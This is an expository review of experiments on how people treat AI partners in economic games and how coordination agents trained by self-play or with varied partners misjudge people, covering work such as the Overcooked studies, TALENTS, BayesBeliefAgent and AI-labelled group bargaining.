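So far, exploitation has meant taking points from a machine. Whether this hurts anyone depends on what happens to the machine's points. Participants in the first American experiments read that their own points would be converted into money, but the instructions did not cover the AI's points. Participants could reasonably have assumed that taking those points would hurt no one.

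Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, reviewed the instructions of 160 experiments on cooperation with machines and found that 132 left out what happened to the machine's earnings. In their own experiment, with 1,198 people in the United States, they varied only what participants were told about those earnings. Some participants divided money between themselves and a passive partner. Others divided it after the partner had chosen to let them decide. The machine's choices came from an algorithm trained to imitate the people who had played that role.

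| Partner, and who receives its earnings | Sharing rate |
|---|---|
| A person, who keeps them | 29.9% |
| A machine, and another participant receives them | 24.3% |
| A machine, and its programmer receives them | 23.5% |
| A machine, with no information given | 14.5% |
| A machine, which keeps them | 13.4% |
| A machine, and nobody receives them | 9.4% |

The sharing rate fell by about 6 points when a machine stood between the participant and another person, and by about 20 when nobody stood behind the machine. Most of the penalty in this experiment therefore came from there being no one to benefit. Keeping the money in that case is not a mistake about the machine, and many people would not call it selfish. (Some participants still seemed to care about the total payoff even when nobody would receive the machine's part of it.)

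An AI agent in an office or on a road usually acts for someone. A person who thinks nobody loses when she exploits it has made a goal error, and the table suggests that telling her whom it acts for would help. That might not help enough if the agent acts for an organisation. Karpus and colleagues repeated the trust game and told some participants that the AI's earnings would go to the institution it represented. Those participants still exploited the AI more than they exploited people.

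People who were told nothing about what happened to the machine's earnings shared about as much as those who knew that the machine kept them. von Schenk and colleagues also asked participants what they thought happened to the money, compared the answers with those of 150 people in a follow-up study, and concluded that people form such beliefs in a self-serving way. If so, people who want to keep the money have a reason to believe that nobody is behind the machine, and low sharing does not simply follow from that belief. A statement that the AI "represents its users" may be vague enough to let them keep believing it.

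### What other people think of helping a machine

Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, asked 299 people directly about the goals of bots. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the statement that bots feel a need or desire for money 26 on average, and the statement that bots behave as if they had a preference for money 65. They gave similar answers about collecting likes on Twitter and avoiding bans on Wikipedia. Participants evidently accepted that a bot can pursue a goal but did not think it would mind failing.

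In the main experiments, a helper decides whether to share money with someone who has none. A punisher watches and, if the helper does not share, can give up a quarter of his own money to make her lose half of hers. A fourth player, the trustor, learns what either the helper or the punisher did and decides how much money to send that player. The amount is tripled, and that player chooses how much to return. Participants knew which roles bots filled, and the trustor was always a person.

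People shared with another person 86 per cent of the time and with a bot 59 per cent of the time. Those who refused to share with a bot were punished less often than those who refused a person (27 per cent compared with 48 per cent). Trustors also sent them more of their money (27 per cent compared with 14 per cent). But trustors sent about as much to people who had shared with a bot (63 per cent) as to people who had shared with a person (68 per cent).

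This suggests that people help partly to impress onlookers, and that helping a bot improves their reputation less because refusing to help one damages it less. The experiment does not prove this explanation, though Makovi and colleagues find it tempting. When participants gave their reasons, 47 per cent appealed to a moral principle if the needy player was a person and 21 per cent if it was a bot, so impressing an audience may not be their only motive.

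In a further study, Makovi and colleagues asked participants to imagine themselves as trustors and say whether helpers ought to share and how many other participants would agree. They paid people for thoughtful guesses, but the trust decisions were hypothetical. Participants who thought more people agreed that one should help or punish gave more extra trust to those who had done so. In two later experiments, trustors learned how much agreement there really was about helping. Under some conditions, this reduced the difference in how they treated bots and people.

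In a group with several human members, a person can treat an AI badly without being wrong about the AI. Suppose everyone in an office thinks people should answer the scheduling assistant's requests promptly, but each believes that colleagues would find this silly. They will all ignore the assistant because they are wrong about each other, so better information about the assistant would not help.

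### Beliefs about how the machine reasons

The experiments with a guaranteed reward, mentioned at the start, concern a different belief, that an AI has already predicted what a person will do. One box always held a dollar. A second box held three dollars if the predictor had foreseen that the person would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, with 601 participants, found that 42 to 45 per cent left the dollar behind when they falsely believed that an AI had predicted their choice, against 15 per cent when a random generator had supposedly decided what the second box held.

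Participants' reported belief in the AI's powers does not quite explain why people gave up the dollar. After choosing, participants estimated how often the AI would match their choice, and the average was about 62 times in 100. Suppose a person treats her choice as evidence of what the AI predicted, and let *q* be the probability that the prediction matches her choice. Taking only the second box is then worth 3*q* dollars on average, and taking both is worth 1 + 3(1 − *q*) dollars. Taking one box is worth more only if *q* is above two thirds. At 0.62, she would expect $1.86 from one box and $2.14 from both, so she should still take both.

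The people who left the dollar also did not rate the AI's accuracy clearly higher than the people who took it did. They may have chosen differently because they reasoned differently. Someone who thinks that the boxes are already full or empty will take both, however good the predictor is, while someone who thinks "if I take only one, the AI will have foreseen that" may leave the dollar behind. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* favours this explanation, and the participants' written comments support it, but the experiments did not measure the reasoning directly.

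In the fifth and last round, 31 per cent of people took only one box, even when the AI had predicted in every round that they would take both. This is about twice the rate with the random generator, although the two rates come from different studies. Human experts' predictions have this effect too. In imagined cases about job interviews, data plans and freelance work, people gave up the sure benefit 27 per cent of the time when an AI had made the prediction, 37 per cent when a human expert had, and 11 per cent when nobody had.

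In a group, this kind of reasoning could reduce exploitation. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a person who thinks the AI has predicted her choice and will match it with probability *q* expects 3*q* from cooperating and 5 − 4*q* from defecting. If she reasons as the one-box choosers may have done, she will cooperate once *q* is above about 0.71. If the AI cannot predict her, she has cooperated because she overestimated its abilities. The experiments did not test this, because they had no second player who stood to gain or lose.

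People's beliefs about machines can also change without much change in their behaviour. Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani (2025), in *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions*, had 1,997 people each play 11 rounds against 20 opponents, in a game that paid more for whichever option fewer players chose. The opponents were always scripted bots. The experimenters called them "bots" to half the participants and "players" to the rest, who learned the truth afterwards. In a survey after the game, the two groups reported different beliefs about their opponents' behaviour, but their cooperation rates differed by only about one percentage point. In both groups, about 30 per cent of people moved towards the majority's choice even though this cost them money.

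That result does not necessarily conflict with the machine penalty, because the less popular option paid more whether or not it was the "cooperative" one, and no single opponent had done the participant a favour that she could exploit. Verginer and colleagues also tested one person among many bots, which is quite different from a group in which several people and several machines respond to one another.

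### The size of the machine penalty

The experiments above give very different figures for the penalty.

| Experiment | With a person | With a machine | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, moving second, United States | 75% | 34% | 41 |
| Sharing with someone who has nothing | 86% | 59% | 27 |
| Repaying kindness, United States | 43% | 22% | 21 |
| Sharing, when nobody receives the machine's earnings | 30% | 9% | 21 |
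| Prisoner's dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% | 13 |
| Chicken, United States | 69% | 56% | 13 |
| Trust game, moving second, Japan | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| Twenty-round prisoner's dilemma, face from the other country | 41% | 34% | 7 |
| Stag hunt, United States | 86% | 80% | 6 |
| Sharing, when another participant receives the machine's earnings | 30% | 24% | 6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% | −1 |

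The differences for the stag hunt and both Japanese games could be chance. The starting levels also differ, which affects how large a drop seems. When sharing falls from 30 to 9 per cent, it drops by 21 points, or more than two thirds. When it falls from 86 to 59 per cent, it drops by 27 points, but that is less than a third. So a designer cannot predict people's cooperation with an AI by applying a single discount to their cooperation with each other.

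The broadest evidence comes from *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), which collected 162 studies and combined 468 results from 146 of them. Each study had to compare people's responses to a human partner and to an artificial one that behaved and performed alike. Participants had to believe that the partner was a person or an agent, but the "agent" could be anything from a fixed set of rules to a machine with a hidden human operator. Some studies only asked people to imagine the interaction.

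On average, people behaved less generously towards artificial partners than human ones and showed them less moral concern. They also saw artificial partners as less competent and likeable, and held them less responsible for their actions. But people trusted artificial partners about as much as human ones, and performed about as well with them. These results fit exploitation better than distrust as a general explanation of why people treated artificial partners less generously.

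Zhou and colleagues found that results varied widely between studies for many of the feelings and impressions people reported, including trust in their partner. An average difference in trust near zero can combine settings where people trust a machine too little with others where they trust it more than a person, so distrust may still be the main problem in a particular group.

The review covered only pairs, and its search for studies ended in February 2024, so it missed most experiments with language-model agents. Some of those experiments suggest that the penalty depends on how the agent behaves. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* reports that people who knew their partner was a machine cooperated with fair agents about as much as they did with people. They cooperated less with agents that nearly always cooperated.

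## What AI members get wrong about people

Many of the mistakes AI members make about people come from training. An agent learns what to expect of a partner from the partners it trains with, and the easiest partner to supply is a copy of itself.

### Practising with a copy

Researchers call this method *self-play*. Suppose two cooks carry ingredients round a ring-shaped kitchen. They score 1 if they both go the same way round and 0 if they meet head-on, and neither direction is better than the other. Self-play then goes roughly like this:

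1. The agent starts with arbitrary settings, which happen to make it go clockwise with probability 0.51.
2. Its partner is a copy and does the same, so going clockwise is worth 0.51 on average and going counterclockwise 0.49.
3. Training strengthens whichever action pays more. The copy changes as well, so clockwise now pays better still.
4. The agent ends up always going clockwise and always scores 1. It no longer meets anyone coming the other way, so it gets no practice at dealing with them.

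A second agent that started at 0.49 would end up always going counterclockwise. It too would score 1 with its own copy, but the two agents would score 0 together. In general, if *S*(*a*, *b*) is the average score when *a* plays with *b*, self-play is a search for the agent with the highest *S*(*a*, *a*). A high *S*(*a*, *a*) is weak evidence of a high *S*(*a*, *h*), where *h* is a person.

The agent in effect expects everyone to go clockwise, which is a behaviour error once it meets someone who doesn't. This error never shows up in the agent's own experience, like the mistake of the person who always headed for the rabbits.

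Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found this kind of split in agents they had trained separately by self-play. In the bottom left corner of a ring kitchen, facing up and holding an onion, some agents preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise circuit, and others preferred to go right, which starts a counterclockwise one.

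Self-play has produced extremely strong players of competitive games such as Go. An opponent's strange move usually helps the agent in these games, but a partner's strange move in a shared task can spoil the result for both.

### The Overcooked experiments

The standard demonstration uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish, and both receive the same reward. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, recorded pairs of people playing and trained a simple model to imitate them. Agents trained by playing with themselves did very well together, but they did significantly worse with the human model than agents that had trained with it.

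The pattern was the same with real people, but weaker. According to Carroll and colleagues, the human-aware agents did better because they adapted to what the person was doing. A planning program also benefited from a model of its partner, but only when that model was exactly right. A rough model of how people play may therefore not be enough.

Most later methods train an agent with varied partners instead of a copy of itself. Designers train a population of agents, freeze them, then train another agent to work well with all of them. In one version, fictitious co-play (FCP), the population includes partners saved from early in their training, so the final agent also practises with less skilled partners.

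Practice with clumsy partners doesn't prepare an agent for people with different goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and only wants to cook tomato soup. An agent trained with Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) ignored her tomatoes and added onions, and the mixed soups were worthless. The agent in effect misjudged her goal, because it played as if she had no preference between the recipes.

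People also differ in their conventions. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, trained an agent with partners that were made to follow different conventions. They tested four agents with 25 people in the ring kitchen. Only theirs beat the average score with a human expert as partner, 3.25, and the margin was barely statistically significant. The players followed several conventions, so an agent that had learned a single human-like convention would have suited only some of them.

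Zhang and colleagues varied the kitchens as well as the partners in training, and also trained their agent to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which it can do well only if it anticipates its partner's move. Each of 73 people played a short game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens. The new agent scored highest, even though it had not trained in those kitchens and four of the other five agents had. People also found it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. The experiment compared agents only with one another, so it doesn't show how close any of them came to a good human partner.

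Their agent had also learned something about its partners' skill. Suppose one pot needs one more onion and a nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained partner, the agent tended to put its onion in the nearer pot and leave the partner to add the last one. With a poorly trained partner, it tended to walk to the farther pot so that at least one soup got started. It is sensible to rely less on a weaker partner, but Zhang and colleagues say that the agent tracked broad skill, not what a particular partner intended.

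### Estimating a partner's strategy during play

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent called TALENTS that estimates its partner's strategy as they play. A program first learns from recordings of many artificial players to predict their next moves, and sorts their play into a handful of strategies. TALENTS then trains with partners of each kind. During a real game, it gives more weight to strategies that predict its partner's moves well, and plays the reply it has learned for the strategy with the most weight.

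People change their minds halfway through a task, so the method must give less weight to older moves. Suppose a partner follows strategy A for 100 moves, and each move has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.2 under strategy B. Each move then multiplies the odds in favour of A by 4. If the partner switches to B, ordinary Bayesian updating will need another 100 moves to get back to even odds.

TALENTS avoids this by redistributing a small share of the total weight equally among all the strategies after every move. If that share is 2 per cent, B never falls below 1 per cent, and in this example it overtakes A on the third move after the switch. When Li and colleagues replaced an artificial partner in the middle of a game, TALENTS adjusted, while a version without the sharing step kept playing as if it still had the old partner and scored lower. Like the hunter's single fixed probability for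 all her days with the AI, that version made no allowance for change.

Li and colleagues also recruited 119 people, each of whom played for four minutes with each of three agents. TALENTS earned significantly higher team scores than the other two. It was weaker in kitchens where neither cook could make soup alone. With unfamiliar artificial partners in such a kitchen, it averaged between 34 and 57 points, depending on its training population, while an agent that did not try to identify strategies averaged 50 to 79. The method also works only if people resemble its training partners reasonably closely, because it can at best match a new behavior to the nearest strategy it has learned.

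### Partners with human limits

Artificial partners also tend to act faster than people. In the TALENTS experiments, the agents could act ten times a second while people managed three or four actions, so Li and colleagues slowed the agents down. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) instead built human limits into the training partners. In their game, two players land a spacecraft, one firing the main engine and the other the side thrusters. The constrained partners react after about 140 to 190 milliseconds, need a short recovery time between actions and miss small changes in speed or tilt.

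Simmons and colleagues compared the agents with 20 people playing alone to see whether the constraints made the agents play more like humans. People pressed the side thrusters 0.94 times a second, constrained agents 1.62 times and unconstrained agents 6.12 times. On a combined measure of 22 features, the constrained agents were 3.5 times as far from people as two random halves of the human group were from each other, and the unconstrained agents were 6.2 times as far.

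The benefit of training with these partners is less clear. Across four kinds of artificial partner, agents trained this way averaged 251 points, about the same as those trained with an ordinary population (252) or by FCP (244). Their scores fell less than the other agents' scores when they met kinds of partner they had not trained with. It is not yet known whether they also work better with people. Simmons and colleagues plan to test this in a study with 100 participants.

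### Offers that agents ignore

A high team score does not prove that an agent understands its partner, because the person may be doing most of the adapting. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) measured how often one player used what the other had provided, for example by picking up an onion that the other had put on the counter. The study tested FCP and three other agents trained with varied partners, in one kitchen where cooperation was optional and one where it was necessary. The final sample had 31 people. The table gives average team scores, including scores with a program trained to imitate people.

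| Agent | Cooperation | With a copy of itself | With a human model | With people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | Optional | 120 | 100 | 76 |
| COLE | Necessary | 200 | 200 | 57 |
| MEP | Optional | 100 | 140 | 50 |
| MEP | Necessary | 140 | 180 | 44 |
| HSP | Optional | 120 | 160 | 41 |
| HSP | Necessary | 100 | 180 | 61 |
| FCP | Optional | 60 | 100 | 23 |
| FCP | Necessary | 80 | 120 | 35 |

Every agent did worse with people than with a copy of itself. Inexperience explains some of this, since nearly two thirds of the people recruited had never played Overcooked. More worryingly, agents scored much higher with the human model than with people, so results with simulated people may considerably overstate how well an agent works with real ones.

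The agents failed to take up between 70 and 98 per cent of people's cooperative moves when cooperation was optional, and 37 to 41 per cent when it was necessary. Biswas and colleagues attribute the higher rate to training, in which an agent that can make soup alone soon learns to do so and rarely discovers that working together might be better. The agents were no more responsive to a scripted partner that kept putting onions on the counter, and two of the four ignored every onion.

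These figures probably overstate how often agents ignored people's offers to cooperate, because the measure counts placing an onion on the counter as a cooperative move whether or not the person meant it as an offer. The measure also doesn't show whether the agent misread the person or preferred its own plan. The agents are older than TALENTS, which might do better. In preliminary experiments, Biswas and colleagues added a reward for useful cooperation during training, and the agents cooperated more without scoring lower on the task.

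### Knowing what a partner is doing and acting on it

An agent can have an accurate model of its partner and still fail to use it. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (Goel, Ellendula and colleagues, 2026) studies agents in which a language model chooses tasks, such as chopping or washing up, and simpler programs carry them out. Suppose such an agent starts chopping while its partner washes dishes, and the partner then switches to chopping. The agent may correctly register the switch but still finish chopping, leaving nobody to wash up.

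BayesBeliefAgent keeps a probability for each task the partner might be doing. If the partner's latest actions would be very unlikely under its current best guess, it stops what it is doing and gets a new plan from the language model. It does this only when the guess had been stable and confident, so that one odd step doesn't make it change plans.

Goel and colleagues compared it with ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent that does not revise its beliefs in this way. All the partners were simulated. The table gives results for the open kitchen.

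| Measure | BayesBeliefAgent | ProAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the partner's task correctly | 79% | 78% |
| Acted unsuitably despite a correct estimate | 20% | 41% |
| Did the same task as the partner | 15% | 30% |

The two agents identified what their partner was doing almost equally well, but ProAgent failed to act on it about twice as often. With one group of partners, an agent that used neither the estimate nor the interruptions scored 1,080 in this kitchen. Adding the estimate to the language model's instructions raised the score to 1,190, using it only to trigger interruptions raised it to 1,405, and doing both raised it to 1,533. Scores varied a lot between games, so the exact gains are uncertain, but their order suggests that using the estimate to decide when to reconsider helped more than including it in the instructions.

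Other versions reconsidered between 43 and 169 times a game with these partners, but scored about the same as BayesBeliefAgent, which reconsidered twice. Where the kitchen forced the cooks to depend on each other, BayesBeliefAgent still acted unsuitably 42 per cent of the time when its estimate was correct, compared with 47 per cent for ProAgent. TALENTS also outscored it in most of the settings that Goel and colleagues tried. Because their partners were artificial, the results do not show how well BayesBeliefAgent would follow a person's changes of plan.

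### Learning social norms from people

People often coordinate through unstated norms. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to extract such norms from a road-crossing game. One player controls a vehicle and the other a pedestrian, and each can speed up or slow down. Both start with 50 points and lose some whenever they change speed. Whoever crosses first gains 50. If they collide, the vehicle's player ends with −100 and the pedestrian's with −150.

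Yang and colleagues recorded 3,456 encounters among 96 people and looked for what distinguished the good ones. They found three features:

- The outcome became clear early. They measured uncertainty over the three possible outcomes (vehicle first, pedestrian first or collision) by entropy, which is 0 when one outcome is certain and about 1.58 when all three are equally likely. It fell quickly in the best encounters and stayed high until late in collisions.
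- The players' attitudes complemented each other, so that one claimed priority and the other gave way.
- The player with the better starting position or speed usually went first. From an equal start, it was more often the vehicle.

Five language models, including versions of DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT, then took over one player's role for two seconds at 6,924 points in the recordings. A separate program trained on the human games estimated what would have followed. Without help, three of the models made collisions more likely than the people had, but did not cross first any more often. A fourth crossed first more often but also made collisions more likely, and the fifth was safer but gave way too much. Telling the models to work out the other player's intentions before acting did not significantly improve their play. Describing the three norms to them did improve it, in somewhat different ways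 for different models.

The language models were too slow to play live, so Yang and colleagues trained faster programs to copy one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under each set of instructions. In live games, pairs made up of a person and the norm-following program earned nearly four times as many points as pairs with the unaided program, and 43 per cent more than human pairs had earned. The nearly fourfold difference is partly due to a low baseline, since these ratios imply that pairs with the unaided program earned only a little over a third of what human pairs did. A program instructed mainly to avoid collisions came within about 12 per cent of the norm-following one. People also earned more themselves when they played with the norm-following program than with any of the others.

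Agents trained to imitate the recordings of people all did worse than the norm-following program when the various agents played one another. Those trained only on the best human encounters did worse than those trained on all of them, apparently because their training data included no recoveries from a bad start. The third norm mattered most when two copies of the same program met, because without it they had no good way to decide which should go first.

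### Assuming that people are too rational

Telling a language model to think about a person's intentions will not help much if the model is wrong about how people decide. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) asked models to predict people's choices between gambles. The models' predictions were closer to the choices of someone who always takes the gamble with the highest average payoff than to the choices people actually made.

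This kind of reasoning error could make a stag hunt fail. Suppose a person thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that her AI partner will hunt stag. With the payoffs used earlier, stag is worth 3.2 on average and a rabbit 3 for certain. An AI that assumes she maximises her average payoff will expect her to hunt stag. But when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people in the 1970s to imagine choosing between an 80 per cent chance of 4,000 and a certain 3,000, four fifths took the certain amount. If she chooses as most of them did, the AI hunts stag alone and gets nothing, even though it knew her goal and how likely she thought it was to hunt stag.

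Liu and colleagues also asked models to infer someone's preferences from her choices, and the models' answers were very similar to people's. When people interpret others' behaviour, they too tend to assume it is rational. So a model can explain a person's behaviour much as another person would and still predict it badly.

These results come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus and may not hold for the much stronger models that have since replaced them. Yang and colleagues tested newer models, but they measured how the models acted, not what the models predicted people would do. The collisions in their experiment could have happened because the models overrated people's rationality or for some other reason.

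### When both sides misjudge each other

An AI can also be wrong about why a person is acting. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), Milli and Dragan consider a robot that learns what a person wants by watching her. She may act *literally*, simply doing the task, or *pedagogically*, choosing actions that will teach the robot what she wants. The robot has to assume one or the other.

Suppose a cook is equally likely to want only onion soup tonight or both onion soup and tomato soup. Her AI helper sees which vegetable she picks up first and must decide what to fetch. The pair scores 1 if the helper fetches the right things and −1 if it doesn't. The helper can also ask her, but that takes time and reduces the score to 0.75.

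A cook who wants both soups and acts literally is equally likely to start with either vegetable. If the cook starts with an onion, a helper that assumes she is acting literally puts the chance that she wants both at one in three, so it asks. A cook who wants both soups and is trying to teach will start with a tomato, because only someone who wanted both would do so. A helper that assumes she is teaching therefore takes an onion to mean "only onions" and does not ask.

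| | Helper assumes she is acting literally | Helper assumes she is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| **Cook acts literally** | 0.8125 | 0.5 |
| **Cook teaches** | 0.875 | 1 |

The worst result comes when the helper reads a lesson into an action that wasn't one. Milli and Dragan prove that, whenever the two share a goal, no other combination can do worse than this one. The proof takes three comparisons:

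1. The literal-minded helper's behaviour is by definition the best reply to a literal cook, so with her it does at least as well as the other helper (here 0.8125 against 0.5).
2. The teaching cook chooses her actions to suit a literal-minded helper, so with that helper she does at least as well as a literal cook would (0.875 against 0.8125).
3. The helper that expects teaching makes the best reply to a teaching cook, so with her it does at least as well as the literal-minded one (1 against 0.875).

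In every combination except the worst, at least one of the two has adapted correctly to the other. A literal-minded helper misjudges a teaching cook, but she understands how it will read her and makes her actions easy to interpret. The worst combination is a literal cook with a helper that expects teaching. The helper sees a message in her actions where there is none, and she has not allowed for anyone reading them that way, so neither makes up for the other's mistake.

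The proof ranks the four results, but it does not determine how much each mistake lowers the score compared with the right assumption. In the table, wrongly assuming that the cook is teaching lowers the score by 0.3125, and wrongly assuming that she isn't lowers it by 0.125. If fetching the wrong things scored 0 instead of −1, the first loss would fall to 0.0625 and the second would stay the same. Wrongly assuming that she is teaching would then lower the score less, although it would still produce the lowest score of the four. An AI should therefore be more careful about reading hidden messages into people's actions when a wrong guess does serious damage.

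How likely people are to teach also matters. With the scores in the table, the helper should assume that the cook is teaching only if the probability of that is above about 71 per cent. Milli and Dragan tested both assumptions on records of human behaviour and found that the literal one worked better even with people who were trying to teach. They suggest that such people are a mixture of the two types. A cook who means to teach but does so only six times in ten would be below the threshold, and her helper would do better to ask.

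## Bargaining, shared targets and networks in groups of three or more

The cook and her helper needed each other, but in a group of three, two members can often reach an agreement that leaves out the third.

Suppose three members have 12 points to divide, and any two of them can fix the division. If they split the points equally, each gets 4. Two of them could do better by taking 6 each and leaving the third with nothing, but then the third could offer one of them 7 and keep 5. Every division can be overturned this way, because two members can always take the largest share from the third and split it. Best-reply reasoning therefore doesn't determine who is left out. A small difference in what the members expect of each other, or in how much they care about each other, may decide it.

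A group of three can also have a majority, so a lone AI agent may be outnumbered by people, or a lone person by AI agents. Each member of a pair can usually work out from the result what the other did, but in a larger group that sees only a total, members may not be able to tell who held back.

### Bargaining under a label

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) ran this 12-point game with 2,234 people in the United States, in 776 groups of three. The players moved around a grid in which each cell stood for one division of the points. Once at least two of them had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds, the round ended and they received the points that cell gave them. A player who was not on the cell got nothing. Each point was worth 25.5 pence at the start of a round and steadily lost value over two minutes, so delay cost everyone money.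 Groups played ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

Every player was a person, but the screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and the labels stayed the same throughout. Players saw their opponents' labels and not their own, so someone whom the others took for an AI had no reason to start out playing differently. Any gap in earnings between the labels must therefore go back to how the others treated them. (About 9 per cent of players said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI opponents were really AIs.)

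In groups with both labels, AI-labelled players earned an average of 72.5 pence a round, about 18 per cent less than the 87.9 pence earned by human-labelled players. The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds. If anything, human-labelled players favoured human-labelled opponents slightly more in their opening offers as the game went on.

| Labels in the group | Human-labelled players earned | AI-labelled players earned |
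|---|---|---|
| Three human | 80.5p | – |
| Two human, one AI | 88.2p | 65.9p |
| One human, two AI | 87.3p | 75.6p |
| Three AI | – | 76.8p |

The three players in each row together earned between about £2.30 and £2.42 a round. The labels changed this total very little, so in mixed groups they mostly moved money from one player to another.

The gap was nearly twice as wide with a human majority (22 pence) as with an AI majority (12 pence). Much of this difference may come from whom each player faces, rather than from people treating an AI worse when they outnumber it. A lone AI-labelled player faces two opponents who can each turn to someone with a human label. When two of the three players have the AI label, each of them has one opponent whom others are just as ready to pass over. In an exploratory analysis, Godazgar and colleagues compared players who had different labels but faced opponents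 with the same labels. The human label was worth 14.7 pence against two human-labelled opponents, 12.1 pence against one of each and 10 pence against two AI-labelled ones, and the differences between these figures could be due to chance. AI-labelled players earned about 11 pence less against two human-labelled opponents than against two AI-labelled ones.

### Exclusion and worse terms

AI-labelled players were part of the final agreement in 83.5 per cent of rounds and human-labelled players in 88.2 per cent. In the rounds where they were part of it, they earned 87.3 and 99.6 pence. To see how much each difference contributes, one can multiply the gap in inclusion by the average payoff, and the gap in payoff by the average rate of inclusion:

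- Exclusion: 0.047 × 93.5p ≈ 4.4p
- Worse terms: 0.859 × 12.3p ≈ 10.6p

Exclusion accounts for 29 per cent of the 15-pence gap and worse terms for 71 per cent. A safeguard for people represented by AI would therefore miss most of the gap if it checked only whether they were included in each agreement. By contrast, Godazgar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with gender labels in the same game, in which women earned less than men mainly because the other players left them out.

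In the 58 per cent of agreements that included all three players, those labelled human still earned about 12 pence more than those labelled AI. Late joiners generally do badly because the first two players don't need them, and the last player to join got 2.6 points fewer than the first. But AI-labelled players were not especially likely to join last, and they still got about half a point less after allowing for the order of joining.

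AI-labelled players got worse terms from the opening offers. With one opponent of each label, human-labelled players first proposed 3.3 points for the human-labelled opponent and 2.4 for the AI-labelled one. AI-labelled players, who didn't know how they appeared to others, made similar offers (3.2 and 2.6). When both opponents had the same label, human-labelled players offered two "humans" 3 points each, keeping about 6 for themselves, and two "AIs" 2.5 each, keeping about 7. So players favoured human-labelled opponents over AI-labelled ones, and also claimed more for themselves when they thought they were the only human in the group.

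Some of the predictions that Godazgar and colleagues registered in advance were not confirmed, including that players would form two-player deals more often with human-labelled partners. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each label made 63 per cent of these deals with the human-labelled opponent, but AI-labelled players in the same position split theirs about evenly (53 per cent). Neither figure shows whom players preferred, because a deal takes two willing players and the first figure comes from groups with a human-labelled majority, the second from groups with an AI-labelled majority.

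They also expected players to keep more for themselves when they made a deal with an AI. On average they kept 5.37 points with an AI-labelled partner and 5.26 with a human-labelled one, a difference that could be chance. (For points, though not for money, the result does pass the more lenient one-sided test that they had planned.)

Finally, they expected a smaller gap when the AI acted on someone's behalf. Half the groups read that some players might be independent AI agents, and the other half that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The gap was 16 pence with the first description and 14.8 with the second. The description could still matter, because the results are compatible with the second one narrowing the gap by about 8 pence or widening it by about 7. But they suggest that the word "delegate" doesn't reliably narrow the gap. Von Schenk and colleagues found a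 much larger effect when they told participants exactly who would receive a machine's earnings, which is much more specific than saying that players "might have delegated" their decisions.

### False expectations or lower regard

The earnings do not show why players offered an AI less. One proposer may think that an AI will accept 2 points where a person would hold out for 4. In this experiment that is a behaviour error, because her opponent is a person and will hold out for 4. He refuses, she turns to the third player, and he ends up with no deal in some rounds and a poor one in others. Another proposer may expect an AI to hold out as a person would, but feel that a machine doesn't deserve 4 points. She also offers less or goes to the third player first, with much the same results.

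As with the machine penalty in pairs, correcting expectations would not help with lower regard, and Godazgar and colleagues leave open whether mistaken expectations or lower regard is more common. An experiment could test this by asking players beforehand what each opponent would accept, much as Karpus and colleagues asked for predictions in their two-player games. Another could let one player impose a division. Nobody could then refuse, so expectations about refusal would no longer matter, and any remaining gap would be due to lower regard.

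AI-labelled players were in fewer agreements than the others, which is weak evidence against the idea that players simply saw AIs as easy to please. Someone who needs only one ally should choose the one who will settle for less, so that idea predicts that AI-labelled players would be in more agreements. The evidence is weak because the people labelled as AIs may have turned down the low offers that the label brought them.

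### Two-player bargaining with a real AI

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, did ask for predictions. They had 78 people at a laboratory in Osaka bargain in pairs over 100 points. The first player made an offer, the second accepted or made a counteroffer, and the first could then make one last offer. Each delay reduced the first player's points to 60 per cent of their value and the second player's to 40 per cent.

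If both players cared only about their own points, the first could offer as little as 16. The reasoning runs backwards:

1. With the last offer, the first player could take practically all 100 points, which two delays would have reduced to 36.
2. To prevent this, the second player's counteroffer would have to give him 60, because 60 points after one delay are also worth 36.
3. She would then keep 40, which one delay reduces to 16. An opening offer of 16 is therefore as good for her as anything she could get by refusing.

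Almost nobody made such an offer. On average, people offered 41.7 points to other people and 38.2 to GPT-5.4, a language model. They proposed an equal split to a person 27 times in 130 and to the model 9 times in 130. Their predictions of what others would offer did not differ clearly between the two settings, and controlling for those predictions did not remove the main differences in behaviour. This suggests that people offered the model less because they had lower regard for it. The evidence is not very firm, because the predictions that Fu and colleagues report cover opening offers and how soon the players would agree, but not how little the other player would accept, which a proposer most needs to know.

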